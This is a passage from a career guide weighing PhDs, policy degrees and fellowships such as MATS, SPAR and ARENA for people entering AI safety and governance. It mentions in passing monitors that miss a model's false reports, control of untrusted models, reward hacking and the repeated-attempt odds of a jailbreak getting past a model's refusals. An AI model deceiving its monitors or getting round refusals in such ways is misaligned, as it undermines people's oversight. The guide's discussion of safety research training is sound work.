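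People still choose most of the questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lacked research taste, but one had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

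For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tested its models' tactical taste by finding 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking the models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the best model's suggestion was better than the human's. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had done badly, so the result doesn't show that models have better judgment than researchers, but the share of the best model's suggestions judged better rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

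Models did worse at strategy. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher judged one clearly better. Other researchers agreed with that judgment an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. Newer models may already do better. Anthropic suggests that taste may be just another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a student who begins a PhD in September 2027 would still be in her first year.

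Rapid progress in AI may be a reason to avoid long training, but it also makes the usual alternative, an engineering job, look worse. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. A new graduate who chooses an engineering job over a PhD may therefore enter the part of research that AI is taking over fastest. If AI learns to carry out experiments several years before it learns to choose them, a PhD is the safer training, but only if the student chooses her own questions rather than carrying out her supervisor's plan. If AI learns both by 2028, what she can contribute before then matters most, which favours starting work now.

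Students can use agents too, if they can afford them. In one Anthropic project, agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The computing cost about $18,000, nearly twice the research budget in the Future of Life Institute's PhD award.

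Bhalgat (2025), writing in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* after four years of a computer vision PhD at Oxford, warns that a large new model may solve a student's problem halfway through her doctorate. To reduce this risk, he recommends choosing questions that will outlast particular models, such as those about data, evaluation and safety. For example, a detector for one model's false reports may be useless two years later, but a good method of checking whether such detectors work could also apply to the next model.

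### Independence and access to frontier models

Critics of the PhD often argue that safety research has more effect inside a company. Yoshua Bengio disputed this in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), an open letter to former students and other researchers at those companies. He accepts that insiders have vastly more information and resources, but argues that the companies' safety work doesn't slow a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a company's quick adoption of a safety method may do harm as well as good, by bringing forward the release of a more dangerous model.

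Bengio also says that safety research has lost priority. OpenAI reports that the documented weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Both claims can be true, because safety work can grow quickly and still fall behind the models' capabilities. A count of weeks also can't show whether anyone delayed a release because of the findings.

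Researchers who don't want to work for an AI company can join an independent organization instead of a university. Joe Benton, a co-author of the study of research taste, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, so he has an interest in where researchers choose to work. METR's advert for technical staff named no required degree, so an experienced researcher may be able to work independently of the companies without a PhD. A beginner will find it harder to get such a job, and a funded PhD may be her most realistic way to work independently.

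The value of independence depends on the research. Suppose a student finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its model's false reports. She can publish the result, while an employee might need permission. But she can test only what the company makes available. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models, which makes such tests cheaper but doesn't let researchers examine an unreleased model from the inside. Relying on free access also makes the research depend on the company's willingness to provide it.

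The German author calls the shortage of computing power only a medium-sized problem, though academics with a promising result on a small model still have to persuade someone with more chips to try it on a large one. Independence is probably more useful than access for someone who wants to check companies' claims. Someone who wants to improve the monitoring of unreleased agents will learn more inside a company, even if she shares Bengio's doubts about it.

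### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose direct work yields research worth *a* per year. A PhD lasting *D* years yields *b* per year, and work after it yields *c* per year. After *T* years, direct work has yielded *aT* and the PhD route *bD* + *c*(*T* − *D*). The two totals are equal when

*T* = *D*(*c* − *b*)/(*c* − *a*)

with *T* counted from the start of the PhD. If a student produces less during the PhD than she would in a job, and no more afterwards, the PhD never catches up. The table keeps *a* at 1 and varies the rest. All the numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how much a PhD improves a safety researcher's later work.

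| Assumption | *D* | *b* | *c* | PhD pulls ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles later output | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 years |
| Raises later output by half | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 years |
| Doubles later output, but the thesis has no value for safety | 5 | 0 | 2 | 10 years |
| Doubles later output, and the thesis is useful safety research | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 years |
| Doubles later output in a shorter, British-style PhD | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.25 years |

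It is tempting to compare these figures with a guess about when AI will replace human researchers. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, warned against treating such a guess as a fixed date, because nobody can predict it reliably. A better calculation spreads the risk over time. Suppose AI has the same chance each year of making human research worthless, and ignore retirement. The PhD then has the higher expected total if the chance that human research still matters at graduation is greater than

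(*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, this threshold is one in three if the PhD doubles later output and one in two if it raises later output by half. Suppose a student thinks there is an even chance that AI will replace researchers within five years. If she treats that risk as spread over time, a five-year PhD beats direct work if it doubles her later output and matches it if it raises her later output by half. If she treated five years as a deadline, she would never start the PhD.

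That result weights early and late research equally. Work done shortly before AI takes over may matter more, because it could affect how safely that happens. If research in the first five years counted twice as much as later research, the same student's two routes would be equally valuable even if the PhD doubled her output. Her view of when safety research is most valuable can therefore matter as much as her forecast of AI progress.

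Another assumption of the model is that people in direct work never improve. If five years of experience raised a worker's output from 1 to 1.5, the break-even point for a PhD that doubles output would move from 7.5 years to 10. If experience alone doubled her output, someone who did the PhD would never catch up. Much of the disagreement between Gleave and his critics stems from different views of how quickly people learn on the job.

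Competition for jobs strengthens the case for a PhD. If a safety organisation would otherwise hire someone almost as good, a new employee adds only the difference between them. The German author makes this point and notes that a PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety. If the job is worth only 0.3 per year by this measure and the PhD 0.5, the PhD is worth more from the start. Jobs after a PhD also have other applicants, but research leads are scarcer than beginners.

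Leaving a PhD early limits the loss if it turns out to be a bad choice. Over 15 years, direct work yields 15 units of output, and a PhD that doubles later output yields 22.5, a gain of 7.5. Someone who leaves after two years having learned nothing useful ends up with 14, a loss of 1. A one-in-eight chance of success is therefore enough to justify starting. If success raised later output by only half, the required chance would be about 29 percent.

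This works only if she leaves. The German author thinks many students who should quit don't, because quitting feels like failure. A student who stays for all five years and is no more productive afterwards loses 2.5. The model also leaves out pay and happiness. Lawsen thinks personal fit matters much more for a PhD than for most career decisions, and a student who knows she works badly alone should probably give that more weight than anything in the table.

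### Advice by role

A future research engineer should normally look for a job rather than do a PhD. Because AI is taking over routine experiments, she should prefer a team that lets engineers propose experiments over one that only assigns them. In an interview, she could ask for a recent example of an engineer's idea that changed the team's plans.

Someone who wants to be a research scientist at a company or nonprofit should apply for jobs and PhD programs in the same winter. As Lawsen says, doing a PhD before finding out whether it is necessary looks like a mistake. An applicant who gets a job with a good mentor can take it and still do a PhD later. Bhalgat recommends one to three years in industry first, since people then start the PhD with sharper questions. Gleave warns that the pay cut will be harder to take after working in industry, and suggests keeping to a strict budget while earning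 the higher salary.

A PhD is a good default for a future research lead if the supervisor is a strong researcher and an attentive mentor, takes safety seriously and lets students choose their own projects. Gleave thinks it is fine for students to begin with other people's ideas and take more control after a year or two. Meanwhile, they can write up their best ideas as one- or two-page proposals. He suggests asking safety researchers whether an idea would matter and other machine learning researchers whether it would work. If the supervisor's grant fixes the topic for five years, a job that offers some choice would be better.

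A PhD suits theoretical research well because the work needs long concentration and little computing power. But AI models now solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so a student shouldn't count on her skill at proofs alone. She should look for a supervisor who will teach her to judge which theorems would help people understand a real system's safety.

A future professor needs the degree, but many posts testing models in government or at independent organisations don't require it.

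PhD students should set a date to decide whether to continue, perhaps at the end of their second year, and write down beforehand what would make them leave. The German author made a similar commitment before starting, and left when the time came, unhappy, unproductive and no longer believing the research would have any impact.

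## Degrees for AI governance and policy work

Some think tanks require a graduate degree, and some government posts accept only graduate degrees in law or public policy, so the choice of degree can matter more in governance than in technical work. A student can take a technical degree and learn about government afterwards, take a law or policy degree with some AI courses, or choose one of the new degrees that combine the two. The combined degrees have titles that match the field most closely, but several require almost no machine learning, and most are too new for anyone to know where their graduates will work.

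### Technical first, policy first or both together

The best argument for starting with a technical degree is that machine learning is hard to learn alongside a job, while junior advisers can learn how committees work by watching them. Technical graduates can also still go into safety research if they dislike policy. But the hiring managers MATS interviewed said many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, so technical graduates will probably need a placement before they can compete for policy jobs.

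A law degree teaches students to read a statute closely and to ask what happens if a company ignores it. Public policy degrees usually add economics and statistics. Both degrees remain useful if a new government loses interest in AI, but their graduates are more likely than machine learning graduates to accept a technical claim that sounds reassuring. For example, a company might report that its model refuses 95 percent of attempts to get dangerous instructions. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). A policy student needs some probability to see this, but doesn't need to know how to train the model.

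Entry rules for specialist policy degrees vary a lot. Brunel University of London's Master of Laws in AI, law and technology accepts computer science graduates with a lower second-class degree (2:2), according to the British careers site Prospects. That degree doesn't by itself qualify anyone to practise law in England. Cambridge's master's in digital policy requires relevant professional experience (Prospects' *Digital Policy*), so it isn't open to someone coming straight from a bachelor's degree.

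Combined degrees cover both subjects in about a year, but they can be expensive. Oxford's will cost British students £34,850 in fees. The government's master's loan is currently at most £13,206, so they would need to find another £21,644, plus living costs. Leeds charges British students £12,400, which the loan would cover.

### What the combined degrees require

The table lists the main British examples, most of which are one-year master's degrees. A 2:1 is an upper second-class degree, one grade above a 2:2.

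| Degree | Length and start | Entry | Compulsory machine learning | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial, MSc AI, Economics and Policy | 1 year, from September 2027, subject to university approval | 2:1 in a relevant subject | No separate module; some Python | Optional internship instead of a project |
| Oxford, MSc Law, Governance and AI | 12 months; first entry expected in 2027–28 | Any of a wide range of subjects; final criteria not yet published | Part of one of three core streams | None listed; group project with industry mentors |
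| Leeds, MSc AI Ethics and Society | 1 year; launch set for September 2026 | 2:2 in social science, humanities or a STEM subject | Part of an introductory module | Two-week online programme; final project can resemble a placement |
| Birmingham, BSc AI and Public Policy | 3 years, or 4 with a placement; advertised for September 2026 but no longer recruiting | AAB at A level, with a high GCSE grade in mathematics | One module, after an introduction to AI | Optional year |
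| Cambridge, MSt AI Ethics and Society | 2 years part-time; next teaching starts September 2027 | 2:1 or relevant experience | None; one module includes technical foundations | None listed |
| Cambridge, MPhil Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms | 9 months, from October 2027 | Many backgrounds; no technical knowledge needed | Technical module recommended, not compulsory | None listed |

What students learn at Imperial depends heavily on their electives. The five core modules in Imperial College London's *MSc AI, Economics & Policy* are a foundation in law, economics and Python; the economics of AI and digital markets; the regulation of algorithms; law and policy across the AI supply chain; and responsible AI. Imperial College London's *AI, Economics and Policy* lists 20 electives, from which students choose six or seven. One student could take introductory machine learning, the mathematics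 behind it, reinforcement learning, language processing, generative AI and formal methods for safe AI. Another could earn the same degree with electives in marketing, digital assets, energy and business models, and would know far less about how to test a model.

Imperial students can spend the summer with an industry or policy partner. The university has links with the Competition and Markets Authority, Ofcom and the European Commission, among others, but these don't guarantee a placement. An applicant who wants to work for a regulator should ask how many internships will be with regulators rather than companies.

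Besides law and politics, every student on Oxford's course must study machine learning, data and large language models in supervised labs, though the university says it isn't trying to turn them all into computer scientists. For the final project, a team of students from different subjects picks a real problem and builds an AI tool or other computational response to it. A team might build a program that helps tenants understand eviction notices, for example. Its members would learn to work with people from other subjects, but building a legal tool is different from drafting a law to regulate such tools.

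The University of Leeds tells applicants that its degree won't prepare them for a technical career in AI. The introduction to how AI works, which also covers the history of AI, takes up 15 of the 180 credits. Students choose between a module on AI regulation and one on creativity and culture, so they could graduate without taking a module devoted to AI law.

Cambridge's part-time degree is for people who already have jobs. They attend four week-long sessions in Cambridge and join online classes in between, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*. The 15,000-word dissertation counts for half the final mark, while the module that includes the technical foundations counts for 8 percent. Cambridge plans for about 65 students and gets around four applications for each place.

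The full-time Cambridge degree gives students more freedom, because they write two essays and a dissertation, each with individual supervision, and none has to match a particular module. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* suggests AI safety and governance as one possible combination of electives and essay topics, and lists negotiation exercises among its teaching methods. The University of Cambridge closes applications for 2027 on 28 February, but its funding deadline is 8 December 2026, and the centre gives December as the final deadline.

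Two older degrees in the United States and Germany require more technical work. The University of Chicago's master's in computational analysis and public policy, which its policy school and computer science department run together, combines programming and machine learning with economics and statistics. The Hertie School in Berlin teaches a similar mix in its master's in data science for public policy. Both take two years, which leaves a summer free for an internship in a legislature or agency. Both also cover the use of data in all areas of public policy, so students who want to regulate AI would have to use their electives and thesis to specialize in it.

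On the scale used earlier for AI majors, a typical one-year combined degree would score 2 for explaining technical matters to non-experts. Oxford's would probably score 1 for machine learning and mathematics, Leeds's 0 or 1, and Imperial's from 0 to 2. All of them would score about 1 for knowledge of how government works, because they teach more about the rules than about how officials pass and enforce them.

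### Universities' claims to be first

In December 2020 Cambridge announced what it called the UK's first master's degree in the responsible use of AI (LBC, *Cambridge University launches master's degree in responsible use of AI*, 2020), a claim narrow enough to be plausible.

Imperial's claim is weaker. Lee and Singleton call its degree the first in the UK to combine technical AI training with economics, law and governance. The headline of Poets&Quants' *Imperial launches UK's first master's on AI's economic policy fallout* (2026) makes a much broader claim. But the University of Birmingham was already running its *MSc AI and Government*, whose core modules include supervised learning, programming and applying machine learning to public sector problems. University College London's economics and political science departments also teach a master's in data science and public policy (Prospects'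 *Data Science and Public Policy (Economics) MSc*). Imperial may be the first to combine all four subjects, but its students can largely avoid the technical AI training.

The University of Leeds described its degree as "unique" in *Creating future AI leaders*. Cambridge has used almost the same name for a degree since 2021, and Birkbeck, in London, uses a similar one too (Prospects' *AI, Ethics and Society*). Edinburgh had a master's in data and AI ethics for 2025–26 (Centre for Technomoral Futures' *MSc in Data and AI Ethics 2025-26 Entry*). The Leeds degree may still be unusual in how it is organised, because staff from more than ten disciplines contribute and no single faculty owns it.

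The University of Birmingham advertised its *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy BSc* as the UK's first bachelor's degree to bridge technology and governance. The published plan covered all three years for students starting in September 2026 and included two compulsory AI modules, worth 40 of about 360 credits. In a separate notice, the university tells applicants that it is no longer recruiting for the degree, without giving a reason. Applicants to a new degree may want to ask what the university will do for offer-holders if too few people apply.

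Applicants to new degrees also have no graduates to ask. The first Leeds students should finish in 2027, and Imperial and Oxford won't have graduates until 2028. Cambridge has a longer record. One graduate from 2023–24 credits the degree's network and reputation with helping him get a full-time job at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The centre chose that story for its website, and an applicant would learn more from knowing how many people in the whole class wanted governance jobs and how many had one a year later.

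### A design for a governance course

A student who already has a good degree may need only one course in AI governance. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a 17-week course for students from any discipline. The researchers object that engineers usually learn to build AI systems, social scientists to assess them and lawyers to govern them, with little contact between the groups.

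| Weeks | Subject | What students do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | AI and society | Discuss cases |
| 3–5 | How AI works | Labs and demonstrations |
| 6–8 | How AI systems fail | Audits for bias, scenario analysis |
| 9–10 | Law and regulation | Moot court, briefings, comparison of countries |
| 11–12 | Ethics | Debate principles |
| 13–14 | Working across disciplines | Interview people whom a system affects |
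| 15–16 | Team project | Policy simulation, with outside feedback |
| 17 | Reflection | Present the project and assess each other |

The best part of the design is the three weeks on failure. Weuts and colleagues sort failures by whether they come from the data, the goal, the system's response to new conditions, its users, or its overseers. One of their examples is a model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors had been treating patients with asthma more aggressively, so those patients survived more often. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients could wait for treatment would have put those with asthma in danger. A student who understands this mistake can see that a law requiring "accurate" models wouldn't prevent it, because the model's predictions could closely match the hospital's records.

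Two weeks is very little time for law. Weuts and colleagues also concentrate on Europe and China, so an American student would need to study Congress and the federal agencies as well. The law also changes faster than teaching materials. Their September 2025 paper still describes a European code of practice for general-purpose AI as due by August 2025, although it had come out in July.

Nobody has shown that the course works. Weuts and colleagues report no results from a class and acknowledge that the field has little solid evidence about which teaching methods work. They want later courses to measure students' ethical reasoning, the quality of the governance documents they write, and how well they work with outsiders. A simple start would be to have experienced government staff grade policy memos without knowing which students had taken the course.

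### Writing a two-page memo on an AI bill

A hypothetical bill shows what a machine learning graduate still has to learn. Suppose she has just joined the office of a member of the US House of Representatives, who must decide by Thursday whether to add his name to the bill and wants a two-page memo on it. The bill would require developers to give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, 30 days before release to examine any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could fine companies that refused.

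Her first draft takes a page and a half to explain how model evaluations work. The explanation is accurate but almost useless to the member, who needs to know whether to sign, what could go wrong and who will be angry. She moves her recommendation to the first sentence and cuts the technical explanation to one paragraph.

Her degree helps with that paragraph. A standard estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters (the model's internal settings) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. A company could therefore build a very capable model and avoid the test. She suggests letting an agency update the threshold.

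A lawyer on the committee staff then tells her that the bill should state who can change the threshold and on what grounds, because since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The agency would also normally have to publish a proposal and consider public comments, which could take a year or more.

She also has to find out who would carry out the bill. CAISI is part of NIST, which develops standards and isn't a regulator, so the bill gives the FTC the power to impose fines. But in the House, the science committee handles NIST and the energy and commerce committee handles the FTC, so two chairs could each hold up the bill. In the Senate, one committee covers both agencies. Nothing in a machine learning degree would have led her to check which committees have jurisdiction, and that may affect the bill's chances more than the threshold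 does.

The bill "authorises" $5 million a year for testing, but Congress decides separately each year how much to provide, which she misses at first. She then works out how many testers CAISI would need. If companies submit 24 models a year and each takes five people one month to test, ten full-time testers are enough as long as the models arrive evenly. If six arrive in the same month, CAISI needs 30. At $250,000 per tester, the annual cost is $2.5 million in the first case and $7.5 million in the second. She notes on the first page that the bill doesn't specify what happens if CAISI runs out of staff, so a 30-day wait could become much longer, or companies could release models untested.

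Finally, she asks whether the bill would override state AI laws. The bill doesn't address this, which companies will dislike because they would rather follow one set of rules. But the member's governor has just signed a state AI law and would dislike a bill that overrode it. A colleague who has worked there for eight years knows that the sponsor would accept an amendment but doesn't want to discuss one until after a hearing next week. The memo recommends waiting until after the hearing, then offering support in return for two changes, one to the threshold and one to staffing.

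A good course could teach much of this, including the committees, the budget process and the limits on agencies. It couldn't teach her what the sponsor would accept, because that information is private and may be out of date within a month. Classroom simulations, such as those at Cambridge or in the design by Weuts and colleagues, let students practise bargaining, but the students don't have to win an election or work with the same opponent next year. They also rarely find out whether their advice was good. Students can partly remedy this by choosing a bill from several years ago, writing the memo using only what was public when its sponsor introduced it, and then looking up what happened.

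### Placements in government

Placement schemes let technical people learn these things while being paid. TechCongress has placed technologists with members and committees of the US Congress since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that began work in 2022, trains people with expertise in AI or other emerging technologies and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks for up to two years. A fellow in a congressional office might write several memos like the one above in a month and see which ones the member uses.

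Europe has no exact equivalent. The Talos Network trains people in European AI policy and arranges placements, mainly at think tanks, where they learn less about how officials make decisions than they would in government. The European Commission's Blue Book traineeship is paid and lasts five months, but it covers every area of policy, so a trainee may be assigned work unrelated to AI, such as fisheries. In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes PhD students for about three months to write briefings for members of parliament. The placement suits someone halfway through a machine learning doctorate who wants to try policy work without leaving the degree.

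The evidence for what these schemes achieve comes mostly from individual careers. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, went from a TechCongress fellowship to a job advising Senator Ron Wyden on privacy and security. But he was already well known in his field and might have found a job in Congress without the fellowship. As with Harvard's safety course, the organisers select people who would probably do well anyway, so a fairer test would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place.

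Horizon has also attracted criticism for its funding. Politico reported in October 2023 that money from Open Philanthropy, a funder especially concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was supporting fellows in offices working on AI policy. Critics feared this would shift lawmakers' attention to distant dangers and away from the harm AI already does. In the schemes' defence, the host office directs a fellow's work, and an office without technical staff may otherwise depend on company lobbyists. But an outside organisation still selects these free advisers. A fellow should tell her office who pays her and be ready to explain the best arguments against her funder's views.

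For someone with a technical degree, a paid placement is usually worth trying before a second degree, particularly if she is American and can work anywhere in the federal government. A law or policy graduate would often gain more from a proper machine learning course than from another year of general AI ethics. A combined degree makes most sense for someone who has little background in either subject, or who needs a master's to qualify for think tank jobs. Before accepting a place, she should list the electives she would take and check that they include both a course in which she trains a model and one taught by someone who has worked in government.

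## Research fellowships and student groups alongside a degree

Students can fill some of a degree's gaps without switching degrees. An average AI major gives them no practice in exercising research taste or working on safety problems, and doesn't teach them how government works. The placements described in the previous section teach students about government, while reading groups, coding courses and research fellowships mostly teach safety research skills. The best-known programmes reject nearly all applicants, so students need a plan that doesn't depend on getting in.

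### What each addition supplies

A student reading group takes the least time, at an hour or two a week. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs less experienced researchers with mentors for part-time projects. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time coding course in London, and MATS runs full-time fellowships in Berkeley and London. A Valencia-based programme on AI evaluation first ran in 2026.

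| Addition | Usual time | Skills it mainly supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reading group | About eight weekly meetings | Knowledge of safety problems | Practice with models |
| ARENA | Four or five weeks, full-time | Machine learning; fast experimentation; knowledge of safety problems | Long research projects |
| SPAR | Three months at 5 to 20 hours a week | Fast experimentation or policy research; knowledge of safety problems | Often the choice of question |
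| AI evaluation programme | Four months at about 20 hours a week | Experimental design; knowledge of safety problems; some law and policy | Long research projects |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks full-time, then up to a year | Fast experimentation; research taste; knowledge of safety problems | Explaining results to non-experts, except in policy work |

The entries are judgments based on what participants do, since nobody has measured the gains in a comparable way. None of the five gives future research engineers much of the practice they need in large codebases. One former MATS fellow, who had left a job as a machine learning engineer, thought they would probably have become a better engineer by staying. A summer job at an ordinary software company may therefore be worth as much to a future research engineer as a fellowship.

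### How MATS works

MATS now runs three rounds a year, and the summer round fits the university calendar best. According to MATS, applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026, and the fellowship lasts from 1 June to 20 August. Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, and policy and governance.

The first stage of the MATS application takes a few hours. Applicants describe their background, write two answers of 200 to 600 words and take a 20-minute reasoning test. They also name two referees, whom MATS contacts only if the applicant advances. On the empirical track, those who pass then take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test alone takes three to five hours.

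The remaining applicants apply to streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Mentors rank the people they want, often after an interview or a trial task, and applicants rank the streams. MATS bases its offers on both rankings. In the latest winter round, applications closed on 6 September and MATS scheduled offers for early to mid-November.

MATS admits about 4 to 7 percent of applicants, who range from undergraduates to experienced professionals. MATS (2026) describes an ideal applicant who usually has either done technical research at postgraduate level or worked or studied in policy, and who knows the field about as well as someone who has finished a BlueDot course.

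In the first weeks, the fellow and her mentor settle on a project. She might arrive hoping to build a general lie detector for language models and, after a few meetings, plan instead to test whether one existing detector still works after a model is trained further. Mentors vary in how often they meet fellows and how much they direct them. A research manager checks on progress and helps with stalled projects. Fellows write a research plan and, at the end, present a poster to other people in the field.

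For summer 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200, a computing budget of $24,000, and free housing, food and travel. The computing budget is more than twice what the Future of Life Institute's PhD award provides for research costs over an entire PhD.

MATS fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month under the winter 2027 terms. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan and poster. More than 80 percent of applicants succeed. About three-quarters of all fellows have continued, so the extension accounts for roughly 60 percent of the time people spend at MATS.

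### Part-time projects with SPAR

SPAR is easier to combine with a degree because its projects are remote and take as little as five hours a week. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Many past participants joined with no research experience. Participants finish by presenting their work at an online event attended by safety organisations.

Each mentor chooses their own team, so competition varies widely between projects. In autumn 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13 percent got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had the same independent chance of success, a 13 percent success rate for one or two would imply about 50 percent for eight. The real figure is lower, perhaps because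 applicants' later choices are a worse fit or because the same weakness puts off every mentor. Applying to several projects is still worthwhile, but a student will gain most from applying to those that need skills she already has.

### Learning to code safety experiments

ARENA's summer 2026 course began with an optional week on neural networks. Participants then spent one week on interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluating language models, and a final week on a project of their own. They worked in pairs, rebuilding models and reproducing published results. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working on one, so an undergraduate faces strong competition.

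ARENA participants rated their own skill in evaluating language models at an average of 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 afterwards. Their average rating for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0. ARENA didn't survey a comparison group, but participants had practised the tasks they rated themselves on, such as building a reinforcement learning agent, so some real improvement is very likely.

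Participants estimated that learning the course material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. One said the course helped mainly through structure and motivation rather than speed. A disciplined student who doesn't get a place could therefore learn much of the material in a summer. SPAR recommends the ARENA curriculum to technical applicants.

Someone who can't leave a job or degree for a month may prefer the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time programme that lasts 14 weeks, according to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*.

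### Student reading groups

The reading group in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) met weekly for eight weeks in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants. Students discussed faulty rewards, deception, ways of controlling untrusted models, interpretability, and legal liability for AI. They had no work between meetings, which made the group easy to fit around a degree but limited how much they could learn. On the scale used for AI majors, the group would raise a student's score for knowledge of safety problems from 0 to 1, and a for-credit course with experiments would raise it further.

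Leading a group is better training than attending one. A student who explains reward hacking to newcomers soon finds out which parts she doesn't understand, and if some of them study law or history, she also practises explaining technical ideas to people without a technical background. Kairos, which runs SPAR, also supports university groups through its Pathfinder programme. Where there is no group, a student can take BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* course online, over six days or six weeks.

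### A university diploma in AI evaluation

The programme on AI evaluation comes closer to a university course. ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network in Valencia, sponsors it. From February to May 2026, participants studied online and then spent a week in the city presenting research. *International Programme on AI Evaluations* lists ten modules, including experimental methods, attempts to make models misbehave, interpretability, and regulation. Each module ended with a small practical project.

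ValgrAI's *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* lists 150 hours of activities and a diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a year of full-time study. The organisers told applicants to expect about 20 hours of work a week, which over four months is roughly twice the listed hours, so it would be safer for a student to plan for the larger amount.

Israel Mason-Williams, a PhD student at the King's and Imperial centre for safe and trusted AI, was one of 40 people accepted onto the programme from more than 600 applicants. In *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, Mason-Williams (2026) says it made him ask more carefully whether a test measures what its designers intended. That habit is useful for anyone who tests models, but one participant's account on his own centre's website is weak evidence about the other 39. The organisers hope to turn the programme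 into a full master's degree. Applicants should check that another round is going ahead before they plan a year around it.

### What the alumni figures show

In an announcement for its summer 2026 round, MATS said about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Its latest figure is 75 percent, for people who finished before 2026. MATS doesn't explain in either announcement how it traced its alumni or decided which jobs counted, so the difference could come from a change in method as easily as from a change in the job market.

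The most detailed results are from a 2024 MATS survey of people from its first four rounds. Seventy-two replied, or 46 percent. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned). Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Together these make 78 percent, but an independent researcher may be living on a short grant, and one respondent had found that too stressful to continue.

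The survey covered about 157 people, including those who didn't reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply were, to 90 percent, if all of them were. People who have left a field probably have less reason to answer a survey about it. A later MATS survey had 123 respondents, and the unsigned analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful alumni were much more likely to take part.

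Of the 2024 respondents, 40 percent had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40 percent had a master's and 20 percent had a PhD. This confirms that people without a doctorate can get into the field, but it doesn't show that they do as well as people with one, because MATS didn't report jobs separately for each group. Some of those without a doctorate were also working on one.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces more than 600 former fellows of several programmes through their LinkedIn profiles instead of asking them directly. It includes only those who mention their fellowship, and people who moved to unrelated work may have deleted it. The author also used AI tools and personal judgment to decide who worked in AI safety, and advises readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

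Even complete alumni records wouldn't be enough to measure a fellowship's effect. MATS accepts a few percent of its applicants, partly for their research record and commitment to safety, and many would have found safety jobs anyway. If 60 percent would have done so without MATS and 75 percent did with it, the program would have added 15 people to the field for every hundred fellows. Thirty percent of the 2024 respondents said they would have come without any stipend, so MATS attracts some very determined people.

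ARENA reported that six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety at the end of its summer 2026 course. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the figure is not evidence that the course helped them get hired.

Former fellows give MATS some of the credit. Among those who had got past a first interview, only 8 percent said MATS hadn't contributed. Most respondents who had published research said the publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, though the most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong. These answers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and people tend to think well of something they worked hard to get into. One respondent had a slightly negative experience overall and came away feeling out of place in the field.

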